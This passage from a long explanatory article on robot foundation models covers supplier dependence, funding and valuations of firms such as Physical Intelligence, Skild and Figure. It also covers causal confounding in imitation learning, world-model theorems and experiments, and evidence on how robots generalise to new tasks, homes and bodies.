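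Dependence on a supplier is another concern. Physical Intelligence presents its ability to update the models behind the API quickly as an advantage, which it is for a customer whose robot is failing. A customer whose robot already works might prefer no change, because a new version could be better on average and still mishandle one particular box, so the customer would have to test the whole job again after an update.

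The network can also fail. In the Japanese technology column *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*, 中村 (2026) notes that some early users of the Physical Intelligence service had connection problems, and that customers still have to connect the robot, test it on site and deal with failures themselves. An onboard model avoids the connection problems but costs more per robot.

Operating data are valuable to both the customer and the model's supplier. Weave got a better model by letting Physical Intelligence train on its recordings, but that training may also help a competing laundry company that uses the same model. A large customer may therefore insist on a private copy of the model. This protects the customer's advantage but deprives the supplier of data that make a shared model attractive.

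In a home, the recordings show people's private lives. Market Business News reports that 1X sells its NEO home robot for $20,000 or $499 a month. NEO starts with only basic autonomy, and owners can schedule help from a remote operator for harder tasks. Owners need to know when the operator can see into the house, what the robot records and who uses the recordings. Running the model on the robot would reduce the need to send images elsewhere, except when a remote operator is helping.

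### Who is paying for robots, and who is paying for hopes

Investors have put far more money into robotics and physical AI companies than customers have. Taylor cites PitchBook data showing that these companies raised $33.4 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $28.7 billion they raised in all of 2025. Funding reflects what investors expect, and demonstrations show what a robot did at least once, but neither shows that a customer found the robot worth its price.

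| Company | Reported valuation | Evidence of use by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | $39 billion | Ten-month pilot at BMW in 2025, with a second BMW project in 2026 |
| Physical Intelligence | $11.5 billion, in talks at about $20 billion | Partners' robots work for paying customers |
| Skild AI | $14 billion | Hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies, by its own count |
| Generalist | $2 billion | Waiting list for access to its models |

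Physical Intelligence's valuation rose from $2.4 billion in November 2024 to $5.6 billion a year later, according to Sacra. By October 2026 the company was discussing a funding round at about $20 billion, although people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that it had no revenue, as Dina reports. By contrast, its partner Ultra says its robots earn revenue in warehouses across the United States, and another partner, Weave, folds laundry for businesses around San Francisco. There is therefore better evidence that customers will pay for work done with these models than that they will pay the models' developer. However, both partners wrote their accounts for Physical Intelligence's website, so they are not independent tests.

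Skild makes the strongest revenue claim. Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*, reports that the company passed $100 million in run-rate revenue in September 2026, ten months after its first commercial deployment. A run rate projects recent income over a full year, so Skild may not have earned that much. If "hundreds of robots" means fewer than 1,000, the run rate works out at more than $100,000 per robot per year, five times the purchase price of a NEO. The revenue may include installation, other services or robots that aren't running yet.

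Ten months before September 2026 is November 2025, but Skild's president also put revenue for 2025 at around $30 million. Either the company earned most of that in the last weeks of the year, or some of it came from something other than commercial deployments. The revenue is also weak evidence about S1, which Skild says can learn a task from one video, because Skild launched it only in August. *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain* (Crow, 2026) reports that the company tested S1 at NVIDIA's factory in Houston and plans to deploy it by 2027.

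Figure's best evidence comes from its customer BMW, which says that Figure 02 placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours during the 2025 pilot in South Carolina, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW also had to add safety barriers and improve the factory's 5G coverage. Before BMW released these numbers, Del Rey (2025) questioned in Fortune whether the work at BMW matched the impression that Adcock and Figure's videos gave of it. The numbers show that the robot did a real job for months, but they don't show what BMW paid or whether a conventional machine would have been cheaper.

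In June 2026, BMW announced a project in which the Figure 03 robot will place jumbled parts on carts in the order the assembly line needs them. BMW's decision to continue working with Figure is better evidence of the robot's usefulness than another video. The job is similar to the one Mercedes-Benz chose for its trial with DeepMind's models, although Figure builds the robot and model together and DeepMind supplies models for other companies' robots.

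All of this is still small compared with ordinary automation. Even if Skild's "hundreds" meant 999, that would be less than 0.2% of the industrial robots factories installed in 2025.

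## What do robots learn about cause and effect?

A robot that repeats one factory job can do well by copying what has worked before. If the objects or conditions change, it also needs to learn what its actions cause, and recordings of successful work are a poor way to learn this. They show what happened after each action, but the person steering the robot chose those actions for reasons that may also have affected the result.

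### Seeing an action and choosing one

Take an invented example, in which people steer a robot as it picks up 200 cups and glasses. They grip the 100 glasses gently, and ten break. They grip the 100 steel cups hard, and none break. In the recordings,

P(break | gentle grip) = 10 / 100 = 10%

P(break | hard grip) = 0 / 100 = 0%

The operators gripped some objects gently because they were glass, and some of those objects broke for the same reason. The material is a confounder because it influences both the action and the outcome. A learner that compares only grips and breakages would wrongly learn that gentle grips break things, and it would squeeze the next glass hard.

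The robot needs a different quantity, P(break | do(grip)), which is the chance of a breakage when someone sets the grip regardless of the material. To calculate it, we take the breakage rate for each material and weight it by how common that material is:

P(break | do(grip)) = P(break | grip, glass) × P(glass) + P(break | grip, steel) × P(steel)

Suppose that a hard grip would break 60% of glasses, that steel cups never break, and that half the objects are glass. Then

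P(break | do(gentle)) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 5%

P(break | do(hard)) = 0.60 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 30%

The hard grip now looks six times as risky as the gentle one, not safer.

A camera can usually tell glass from steel, so a policy could compare glasses only with glasses. It still couldn't work out the 60%, because nobody in the recordings gripped a glass hard. More recordings by the same careful operators wouldn't help. The robot would have to squeeze some glasses and count the breakages, or get the information from another source, such as text. Glass is often described as brittle in text, but the force at which a particular wine glass cracks is rarely given.

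### Copying an expert for the wrong reason

A policy that learns from demonstrations can also misidentify the cause of the demonstrator's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When the network drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it never gets its cue to brake. If the developers hide the dashboard, the same network has to use the view of the road, and it drives well.

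Ordinary imitation learns p(A | X), the probability of the expert's action A given the observation X. In driving data, for example, a lit brake light predicts braking, but switching the light on by hand would not make a driver brake. Once the policy is in control, its own actions change what it observes, and the link between light and brake no longer holds. The policy needs p(A | do(X)), the probability that the expert would take action A if someone set X by hand.

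de Haan and colleagues tested this on a car climbing a hill, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games, all simulated. They trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations with the same kind of network. One policy in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. In control of the task, however, the policies with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the better predictor was the worse player.

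Wang and colleagues compared two driving policies in a realistic video game, one that received the car's recent path and one that did not.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so they are weaker evidence than the distances. Still, the policy that matched the recordings better drove about half as far.

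The remedy is to experiment. de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs hidden, let it attempt the task with different subsets visible, and kept the inputs that went with high rewards. On the hill car and the hopping robot, this method found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of attempts. Images were harder because another network first had to break each picture into separate factors, and that step lost some performance. They tested the method only on simple tasks with a deliberately added distraction.

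Later researchers looked for remedies that were easier to apply. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on policies that repeat the previous action, which it describes as a widespread form of the problem, and its method needs only recordings. Engineers can usually choose how a system starts, so Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), vary the starting state to find out which observations a policy should ignore.

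None of these experiments used a VLA, but many VLAs receive a similar clue, such as the robot's joint positions in π0. If the arm in the demonstrations usually stayed still for a while after stopping, a policy could learn to keep a stationary arm still, and then stall in front of a drawer it should open. The policy could still score well on held-out recordings despite this flaw.

### Must a capable robot learn the causes anyway?

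A policy can succeed in one kitchen by relying on a shortcut, but shortcuts seem much less likely to work under every possible change to that kitchen. Two theorems from Google DeepMind make this intuition precise.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision after observing part of its environment. The environment is a causal network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. An outsider can then intervene, for instance by fixing a variable or shifting its value. The agent's regret, δ, is how far its expected score falls below the best possible:

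δ = expected score of the best policy − expected score of the agent

The theorem covers agents whose regret stays within a small bound, δ, after every such intervention, including random mixtures of them. Such an agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal network of everything that affects its score. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal, and for small δ the error in the network's probabilities grows in proportion to δ.

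The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a robot scores 1 for using a firm grip on a greasy plate or a light grip on a clean one, and 0 otherwise. An unknown share p of plates is greasy. We tell the robot that we have left each plate alone with probability q and buttered it with probability 1 − q. The chance of grease is now

q × p + (1 − q)

An optimal robot switches grip when this chance passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.625, then 0.625p + 0.375 = 0.5, so p, the share of plates that are greasy, is 20%. We can work this out without inspecting the plates or the robot's internals. With more variables, we can use the same kind of question to find out which variables cause which others.

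The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because coping with unannounced changes is harder. It holds for "almost all" environments, excluding those whose numbers happen to cancel exactly. It also requires that the agent's decision not alter the parts of the environment that determine its score. This restriction is more serious for robotics, because a robot's job is to alter those parts. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version without this restriction and give the example of an industrial robot that moves about, uses tools and transforms products.

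The other theorem is about new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, with fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the full state, always acts the same way in the same circumstances, and accepts goals made of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then that one". For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then its choices determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

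|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

This proof also relies on forced choices. Suppose a plate slips from a certain grip with an unknown probability. We offer the robot two goals for its next 20 lifts, "at most k slips" or "more than k slips", and it has to commit to one with its first action. If the true probability is 10%, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" for k = 0 and k = 1, and "at most k" from k = 2 upwards. The switch at k = 2 lets us estimate the probability as 2/20, or 10%.

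The bound is loose unless the agent can handle very long goals. With P = 10% and δ = 10%, it works out as follows:

| Steps in the longest goals, n | Largest possible error in P |
|---|---|
| 11 | 14 percentage points |
| 101 | 4.5 percentage points |
| 1,001 | 1.4 percentage points |

The possible error is proportionally largest for rare events. If the plate slips once in a hundred lifts and n is 101, the possible error is about 1.5 percentage points, more than the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating that accident as impossible. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities.

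The two theorems require different amounts of causal knowledge. An agent that can reach any goal must know what follows from its actions, but it need not know how two variables that change in the same step affect each other. For example, it might know that pulling a tablecloth moves the plate and glass on it without knowing whether the plate pushes the glass. An agent that copes with changed environments must also know this, because the glass may move differently if someone removes the plate.

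*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the goal theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. Such agents are closer to real robots, but the goals in the proof refer to the true state, so an agent can reach one without being able to tell that it has. Moving at random is also an optimal way to reach these goals, because the set-up doesn't penalise delay. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false, and every robot benchmark in the earlier sections has a time or step limit.

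### Why the theorems don't settle the matter for present robots

Both theorems apply only to an agent that already does well across an enormous range of changes or goals, and no robot has shown that it can do this. Many VLAs fail when a scene changes modestly, and GPT-6 Astra did much worse on EBench's long tasks than on its short ones.

Richens and colleagues found that their method could work even when an agent fell well short of the theorem's standard. They trained an agent in a random simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length they tested, the agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing useful about it. They could still recover the environment's probabilities with a small average error, as long as the agent did well on average. But a kitchen has far more than 20 states, and nobody has recovered a kitchen's physics from a vision-language-action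 model this way.

Even where a theorem applies, it shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. A robot that fails the theorem's standard may still have a world model, since it might understand the plate well but plan badly. To find out what a particular robot has learned, researchers have to build the world model in explicitly or test for one.

### Predicting first, then planning

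Researchers use "world model" for different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. It adds that some people think any policy contains a model of the world. For a robot, it matters whether the model can predict what would happen if the robot acted differently.

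Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, who published V-JEPA 2 in 2025, first trained the network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict lists of numbers summarising the missing content, rather than its pixels. This let the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact flicker of a reflection.

The developers next froze this network and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given the summary of the current image, zₜ, and a proposed arm movement, a, the predictor F estimates the summary of the image that would follow. A person gives the robot its goal as a picture, and the software looks for the movement whose predicted result comes closest to the goal's summary:

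choose a to minimise | F(zₜ, a) − z_goal |

The robot finds a movement by trial and error inside its world model. It samples many random movements, predicts the result of each, keeps the best few, samples new ones near them and repeats. The arm then carries out the best movement, the robot takes a new image, and the search starts again.

This method completed 80% of pick-and-place attempts with a cup and 65% with a box, using real Franka arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. Octo, an older robot policy, completed 15% and 10%. The tests were small, the robot needed pictures of intermediate goals as well as the final one, and moving the camera could worsen its performance. Each movement took about 16 seconds to plan, while a comparable planner that predicted video with NVIDIA's Cosmos took about four minutes.

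Because the planner supplies the action itself, V-JEPA 2's predictions address the "do" question. Their accuracy depends on the recordings used for training. A predictor trained on our 200 cups and glasses would have no basis for predicting the result of a hard grip on a glass. It might even generalize from the intact steel cups and predict that the glass survives, and a planner that searches for good predicted results would then choose the hard grip.

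### How world action models use video

A WAM works the other way round. The video generator behind it turns random noise into frames step by step, much as π0's flow matching turns noise into movements. Developers train it further on robot recordings so that frames and actions emerge together. Its joint prediction can be split into two parts:

p(video, actions | image, request) = p(video | image, request) × p(actions | video, image, request)

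The first part predicts a video of the task going well, and the second finds movements that would produce that video. Some WAMs compute both at once, but the formula still shows why ordinary video is useful. A film of a person putting a plate on a stove can train the first part even though it contains no motor commands.

Lee describes DreamZero, from NVIDIA, as a leading example. Its developers reported in early 2026 that the 14-billion-parameter model could control a robot in real time, making about seven predictions a second, and that it did more than twice as well as VLAs on new tasks and in new places. But in results that Wu and colleagues collected from RoboLab, an outside benchmark, DreamZero succeeded in 25.7% of attempts, slightly fewer than π0.5. Several newer WAMs beat both.

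A WAM of this kind predicts what a demonstrator's success would look like. If it had trained on our operators' demonstrations, it would predict a gentle grip on an intact glass and then carry it out. That would be the right action, but the model would choose it without estimating what a hard grip does. This approach is often enough, though it helps the robot little when the demonstrators' choice is no longer right, as with the buttered plate.

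Developers also use world models away from the robot. According to Lee, DreamDojo learns from people's first-person videos and generates what would happen when a robot acts, so developers can test a policy or compare plans without running the robot. NVIDIA's Cosmos generates training data. Both uses depend on the model correctly predicting what happens when actions go badly. If it never predicted that a glass would break, a clumsy policy would look safe in testing.

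### Do video models learn physical laws?

Generated video can look convincing without following any law of motion. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues tested this with a simulator that draws simple shapes moving at constant speed, colliding or falling. Because they knew the simulator's exact laws, they could measure every error. Larger models trained on more video were almost perfect on speeds and sizes within their training range. Errors were about ten times larger outside that range, and making the model bigger did not fix them.

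When the training videos contained slow and fast balls but no medium-speed ones, a model given a medium-speed ball tended to make it slow or fast. When an object's combination of colour and shape conflicted with the training examples, the model kept the colour and changed the shape, so a ball could turn into a square as it moved. Kang and colleagues conclude from these mistakes that the models matched each new case to the most similar one in the training videos, and relied more on colour than on size, speed or shape.

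The models did better at combining familiar elements in new ways. As the training set grew from 6 kinds of scene to 60, the share of videos showing new combinations that were physically abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. A kitchen largely contains familiar objects in new arrangements, so a model with wide enough experience could be useful to a robot there without having learned Newton's laws.

Motamed and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called Physics-IQ to test commercial and research models on films of real events. A model sees the start of a film, such as one of liquid pouring, and has to continue it. The researchers filmed each event twice and defined a score of 100% as the similarity between the two takes. The best model scored less than a third of that, and the models that made the most realistic pictures were not the ones that predicted the physics best. Video generation changes quickly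 and those models are nearly two years old, so the score is weak evidence about the best current models. The method is still sound, because it compares events rather than picture quality.

### Hidden world models in sequence models

A language model has no built-in simulator, but one could form inside it during training. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues, discussed by Richens and Everitt, in which a small GPT model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. The researchers could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards that could not have occurred in the training games. This intervention on the model's own representation is much better evidence than a correct prediction.

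In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a model can predict legal turns without learning a consistent street map. They trained models on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn, which is the usual test of whether a model has learned the streets. The researchers also tested for consistency. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow the same turns afterwards, and a model should be able to distinguish routes that end at different junctions. The models often failed these tests, and the street map implied by their predictions contained roads that don't exist and are physically impossible. When the researchers forced detours, performance dropped sharply for a model trained only on shortest routes, while one trained on random routes did better.

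That last result fits the example of the glasses. Taxi drivers who always take the best route never show what happens after a wrong turn, and careful operators never show a robot gripping a glass hard. Robot demonstrations likewise mostly show efficient ways to do a task.

In a 2025 study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict accurately. When they trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, its outputs did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formulas that fitted them best differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model's accurate orbit predictions had come from something other than the law that generated the data.

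The Othello and taxi results are consistent with each other. A sequence model can form a usable internal state of its world, but a high score for next-step prediction doesn't guarantee that it has formed one. All of these experiments used small models trained on a single subject, so we can't infer from them what GPT-6 Astra has learned about plates.

### LeCun's case against language models, and the reply from 2026

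Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and is one of V-JEPA 2's authors, has argued for years that language models lack the model of the physical world that an intelligent agent needs. Part of his argument is about data. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in around two megabytes of visual information a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

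That is about as much as all the text a large language model trains on, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A small child therefore gets as much data from looking as a language model gets from almost everything people have written. (The comparison is rough, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical and a sentence usually isn't.)

The other part of LeCun's objection is about planning. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an agent that predicts the results of several actions and chooses the best. A model that produces the next word or movement has no separate step for this. He also thinks that generating every pixel of the future wastes effort on unpredictable detail, so his objection extends to many WAMs.

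Astra's record is the strongest objection to LeCun's argument. Without fine-tuning for robots, Astra beat most of the policies that had trained on EBench's own tasks. A model of this kind can therefore do useful physical work, even if LeCun's argument seemed to suggest otherwise.

His claim about what such models lack is harder to refute. Astra learned from images as well as text, and perhaps from robot recordings too, so its success doesn't show that text is enough. It also used inverse kinematics and got a new view after every command. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, meaning that a machine that keeps looking needs to predict very little. Astra often worked this way in its successful runs, where it tried something, detected that it had failed and tried again.

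Some of Astra's checks are small experiments. Yao and colleagues instructed it to close the gripper while stationary, lift by one centimetre and confirm that the object moves with the gripper. Lifting is an intervention that distinguishes a firm grasp from fingers that are only near a cup. Because the routine came from the prompt, we can't credit Astra with inventing it, although other frontier models on real arms also checked their grip by lifting.

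Wu and colleagues tested prediction more directly. They had Astra choose its next movement while the arm was still carrying out the previous one, so it had to anticipate where the robot would be when the next movement began. Success fell from 58.3% to 51.7%, a difference of only four attempts out of 60, but the partial-progress score fell further, from 68.3 to 53.6. They report that Astra struggled to anticipate the future state and concentrated on the immediate movement. In another version, Astra could send several commands together without seeing what happened in between. It did so about 30% of the time, with three commands on average, and its success rate rose. Most of these sequences were routines such as approach, grasp and retreat. So Astra can rely on how a familiar movement usually goes, but it had difficulty working out a future position from a movement in progress.

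Looking again after each step works well when a mistake can be undone, such as misplacing a block. It doesn't help when a robot cracks a glass, because the next image shows the crack only after the damage is done. Contact is similarly difficult because force builds up between images. In EBench, Yao and colleagues found that Astra had to infer the shape of each contact from ordinary colour images, and it usually failed at the most precise tasks. Wu and colleagues themselves expect that dexterous hands, touch and walking will need abilities beyond locating objects. LeCun's argument is still persuasive for these tasks, though V-JEPA 2 hasn't solved them either.

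Success rates alone won't show which side is right, because a robot can succeed by predicting well or by correcting quickly. In a better test, researchers would show a model the careful operators' recordings and ask it how many glasses would break under a hard grip, or whether a buttered plate would slip, before letting the robot try. None of the robot studies above did this.

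## How far does a robot's learning carry over to new tasks, places and bodies?

A robot that can put one plate on one stove may next face a new plate, a new kitchen, a new request or a new pair of arms. Developers use "generalisation" to mean success in any of these cases, but the cases test different abilities.

| What changes | Example | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Background or object | A striped plate on a dark counter | Recognising the plate |
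| Place | A house the robot has never entered | Recognition, plus unfamiliar handles and doors |
| Task | Standing the plate in a rack | Combining known skills |
| Body | A longer, heavier arm | How commands turn into movement |
| Physical conditions | Butter on the rim | How movement turns into results |

In the notation of the last section, a causal model of the kitchen gives

P(next state | state, do(action))

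for any action the robot might take. A striped plate changes the camera image but leaves this probability as it was. Butter changes the probability itself, because the same grip now has a different result. With a new arm, the plate behaves as before, but the same motor command moves the gripper somewhere else. A new task changes no physics, yet it can require knowledge that the demonstrations never supplied, such as how a plate behaves when it stands on its edge.

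Tests with new bodies, new physical conditions and some new tasks therefore give the best evidence about whether a robot has learned a general causal model. Developers mostly test new rooms, objects and requests instead, and none of the experiments below changes only an object's friction or weight.

### Pooling recordings from many robots

A group of 21 institutions pooled their data, whereas RT-1 relied on recordings from one kitchen. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) describes the pooled data, more than a million recordings from 22 robot bodies, which the group released with policies trained on it. Robots with different arms might still learn from one another, because any robot has to grip a cup before lifting it.

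π0.5 later provided a direct test of this idea. Black and colleagues retrained it without the recordings of fixed arms in varied places, and then without the laboratory recordings of other robots doing varied tasks. Leaving out either set made the wheeled robot significantly worse at household jobs, and leaving out both did more harm still.

### Unfamiliar homes

Black and colleagues also tested π0.5 in three real homes that weren't in its training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, tasks that often took two to five minutes. It did consistently well in all three homes, with ten attempts at each task. The scores include credit for partial work, so a robot that moves half the dishes gets about 50%, and a good average doesn't show how often it finished the task.

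The team trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations to find out how many places a robot's training has to cover. Each version used the same number of different examples, so only the variety of places changed. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version with 104 locations did about as well as one that had trained in the test homes.

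Training in a variety of places wasn't enough on its own. Versions of π0.5 trained without the rest of its training mixture did much worse, including one that had trained in the test homes. For these jobs, data from other robots and other kinds of training helped more than training in the test homes.

The robot kept having trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and stiff cabinets, and its own arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe. These failures had little to do with recognition. A new handle, for example, may need a different pull, which the robot has to work out from how the handle moves.

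### New tasks from old skills

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on tasks for which it had deliberately recorded no data. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *π0.7*. It has about 5 billion parameters and learned from good demonstrations, failed attempts, runs by older policies and videos of people at work, a much broader mix than π0.5's. Training on such a mixture can make a policy worse, because it may learn an average of good and bad technique.

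The developers therefore labelled each robot recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, the software sets these labels to quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, the version trained with labels kept improving as the developers added poorer recordings, while a version trained without labels could get worse.

π0.7 can also receive pictures of what its cameras should see a few seconds later. A separate image model draws them from the current view and the next instruction, and the policy finds movements that lead there. A picture can show how to hold a fridge handle, which "open the fridge door" leaves out. The pictures helped most when a request went against habit. In the training data, food went from the fridge to the microwave and never back, and π0.7 needed the generated pictures to do the reverse reliably.

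The robot could do some short tasks, such as scooping rice into a rice cooker or spinning a desk fan, from an instruction alone. For long tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, it needed a person to talk it through the steps. A planner trained on those spoken instructions then directed the robot about as well as the person had, without any new recordings of movement.

It is hard to establish how new these tasks were, because similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets. Ai and colleagues concede that they can't say for certain what is unseen in such a large collection. They argue that this kind of generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills, which is probably enough for a user who just wants the task done. But a model trained on video of an air-fryer drawer sliding out has less to infer about cause and effect than one that wasn't.

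A better-controlled experiment separated the effect of the data's variety from that of its quantity. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth. In the company's own tests, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

### New bodies

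Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its laundry-folding data on light two-armed robots and none on its pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, heavier and harder to steer precisely. π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e arms in 80% of attempts. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. The operators worked by remote control and would presumably have improved with practice, so the result doesn't show that π0.7 folds as well as a person does by hand.

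π0.7 also changed its technique. Operators of the light robots often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e π0.7 lowered the gripper straight down, which suits those arms better. It may have learned how a different body changes the effect of a movement. However, only the combination of task and body was new to π0.7. It had already trained on recordings of the UR5e doing other jobs, and could have taken the vertical grasp from them.

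Developers usually record at least a little data on a body that a model has never controlled. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that DreamZero adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of "play" data, meaning recordings of the robot handling things without a set task, and could still attempt new tasks afterwards. That is very little data by the standards of robot training. It probably teaches the model how its commands move this particular arm, since that is what changes with a new body.

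### Developers' scores and outside tests

Two larger tests of new tasks appeared in November 2026. LiberAI (2026) tested its world action model, Liber-0, on 60 tasks proposed by GPT-6, with ten attempts at each. The model had trained on robot data, but not on demonstrations of these tasks.

| Tasks, 200 attempts per group | Success |
|---|---|
| Pick and place | 63.5% |
| Other manipulation | 34.0% |
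| Challenging tasks beyond pick and place, and long tasks | 10.5% |
| All | 36.0% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If half had been pick-and-place and the other two groups had split the rest equally, the same robot would have scored about 43%. A single percentage for "new tasks" therefore means little without the list of tasks.

In the other test, WALL-OSS-1.0, from X Square Robot, reportedly scored 55.1% on 312 tasks chosen by evaluators. This result can't be compared directly with Liber-0's because the tasks and robots differed. If the evaluators are independent, letting them choose the tasks prevents a developer from picking ones that suit its model. *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), on an earlier model, points out that developers almost always report results for VLAs after fine-tuning them on the task being tested. X Square Robot tested that earlier model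 on 17 tasks before any such fine-tuning, and it made substantial progress on several, including one with a deformable object that the team had held out of training.

Independent tests are scarcer. *RoboArena* (2025) introduced a system in which evaluators at different sites compare two policies on the same task, and many comparisons produce a ranking. The first ranking covered seven openly available policies. To check it, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task. By comparison, a typical developer's test uses 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. All seven policies ran on one standard robot set-up, DROID, so the results cover new tasks and places but not new bodies.

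In the RoboLab results described earlier, the best of the trained policies succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts, well below the 60–80% that Physical Intelligence reports for π0.7 on new tasks. π0.7 is a newer model, and RoboLab used different tasks and simulated images. Each of these differences could explain part of the gap. It seems sensible to treat developers' figures as optimistic until outsiders repeat the tests.

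### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks would be hard even for a robot that rarely made mistakes. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, a ten-step job succeeds with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A robot would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time to finish 95% of ten-step jobs. At Liber-0's pick-and-place success rate of 63.5%, five steps in a row would succeed about 10% of the time.

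Real steps are not independent. A slightly crooked grasp can ruin the placement three steps later, or leave the robot in a position that no demonstrator ever reached, where its policy is less reliable. Retries help, as they did with three-step plans. If the robot repairs half of its failed steps, it finishes the ten-step job about 78% of the time.

### Learning from people's hands

Recordings of people are far cheaper than recordings of robots, but they contain no robot commands. Robot demonstrations contain these commands, but *tau0 wm*, a page by the robotics company AgiBot on its own world model, notes that they cover few scenes.

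Researchers call the mismatch between bodies the embodiment gap. A person may slide four fingers under a plate and hold it with a thumb on top, while a two-fingered gripper has to pinch the rim. The robot's wrist bends differently, its cameras sit elsewhere, and its arm may not reach as far.

A model can infer substitutes for the missing commands from the video itself. *DreamDojo* learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video with latent actions, short lists of numbers that summarise what changed between frames. A model can learn what tends to follow each latent action, and later training on a particular robot connects those numbers to its motors. In principle, this teaches the consequences of actions as well as their appearance. But such videos, like the careful operators' recordings, show few bad grips.

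Varied robot data also seem to make human video more useful. Physical Intelligence found that as pretraining became more diverse, the network's representations of human and robot recordings overlapped more, and that this overlap was associated with better performance in new situations. DreamZero's developers report that 10 to 20 minutes of video from people or other robots, without motor commands, improved results on unseen tasks by more than 42% in relative terms, which would raise a 20% success rate to roughly 28%.

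LiberAI tried to narrow the gap between people and robots by changing both the human recordings and the robot. People wore gloves that recorded the pose and path of their hands, and the company built a robot with human-like hands, a flexible waist and cameras placed to match the human recordings. In one comparison, 10,000 hours of glove recordings produced better results than 2 million hours of web video, 200 times as much, after the same further training on robot data.

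The obvious explanation is that the gloves measured the action while the videos only showed it, but the recordings probably differed in other ways too. LiberAI controlled the camera position and could choose useful tasks in its own recordings, which it couldn't do for videos that other people had uploaded to the web. Training on the glove recordings without the hand measurements would show how much the measurements contributed.

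Another test covered skills missing from the robot demonstrations. When those demonstrations included only pick-and-place, the policy scored 2.2 out of 100 on other kinds of manipulation. Adding glove recordings of people performing other actions raised the score to 47.5, and more varied glove data raised it to 54.6, close to the 56.3 achieved with robot demonstrations of both kinds of task. The scores are the company's own and give credit for partial progress, but they are good evidence that a robot can learn types of action from people, though this robot was built to resemble a person.

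LiberAI also reports that training on a quarter of its robot demonstrations plus all of its glove demonstrations gave a score of 75.6, compared with 72.8 for training on all of the robot demonstrations. The mixed set was 25% larger, so the comparison slightly favours it. The result would still matter to a developer if an hour with a glove costs them much less than an hour with a robot.

### DYNA-2 and what a scaling law predicts

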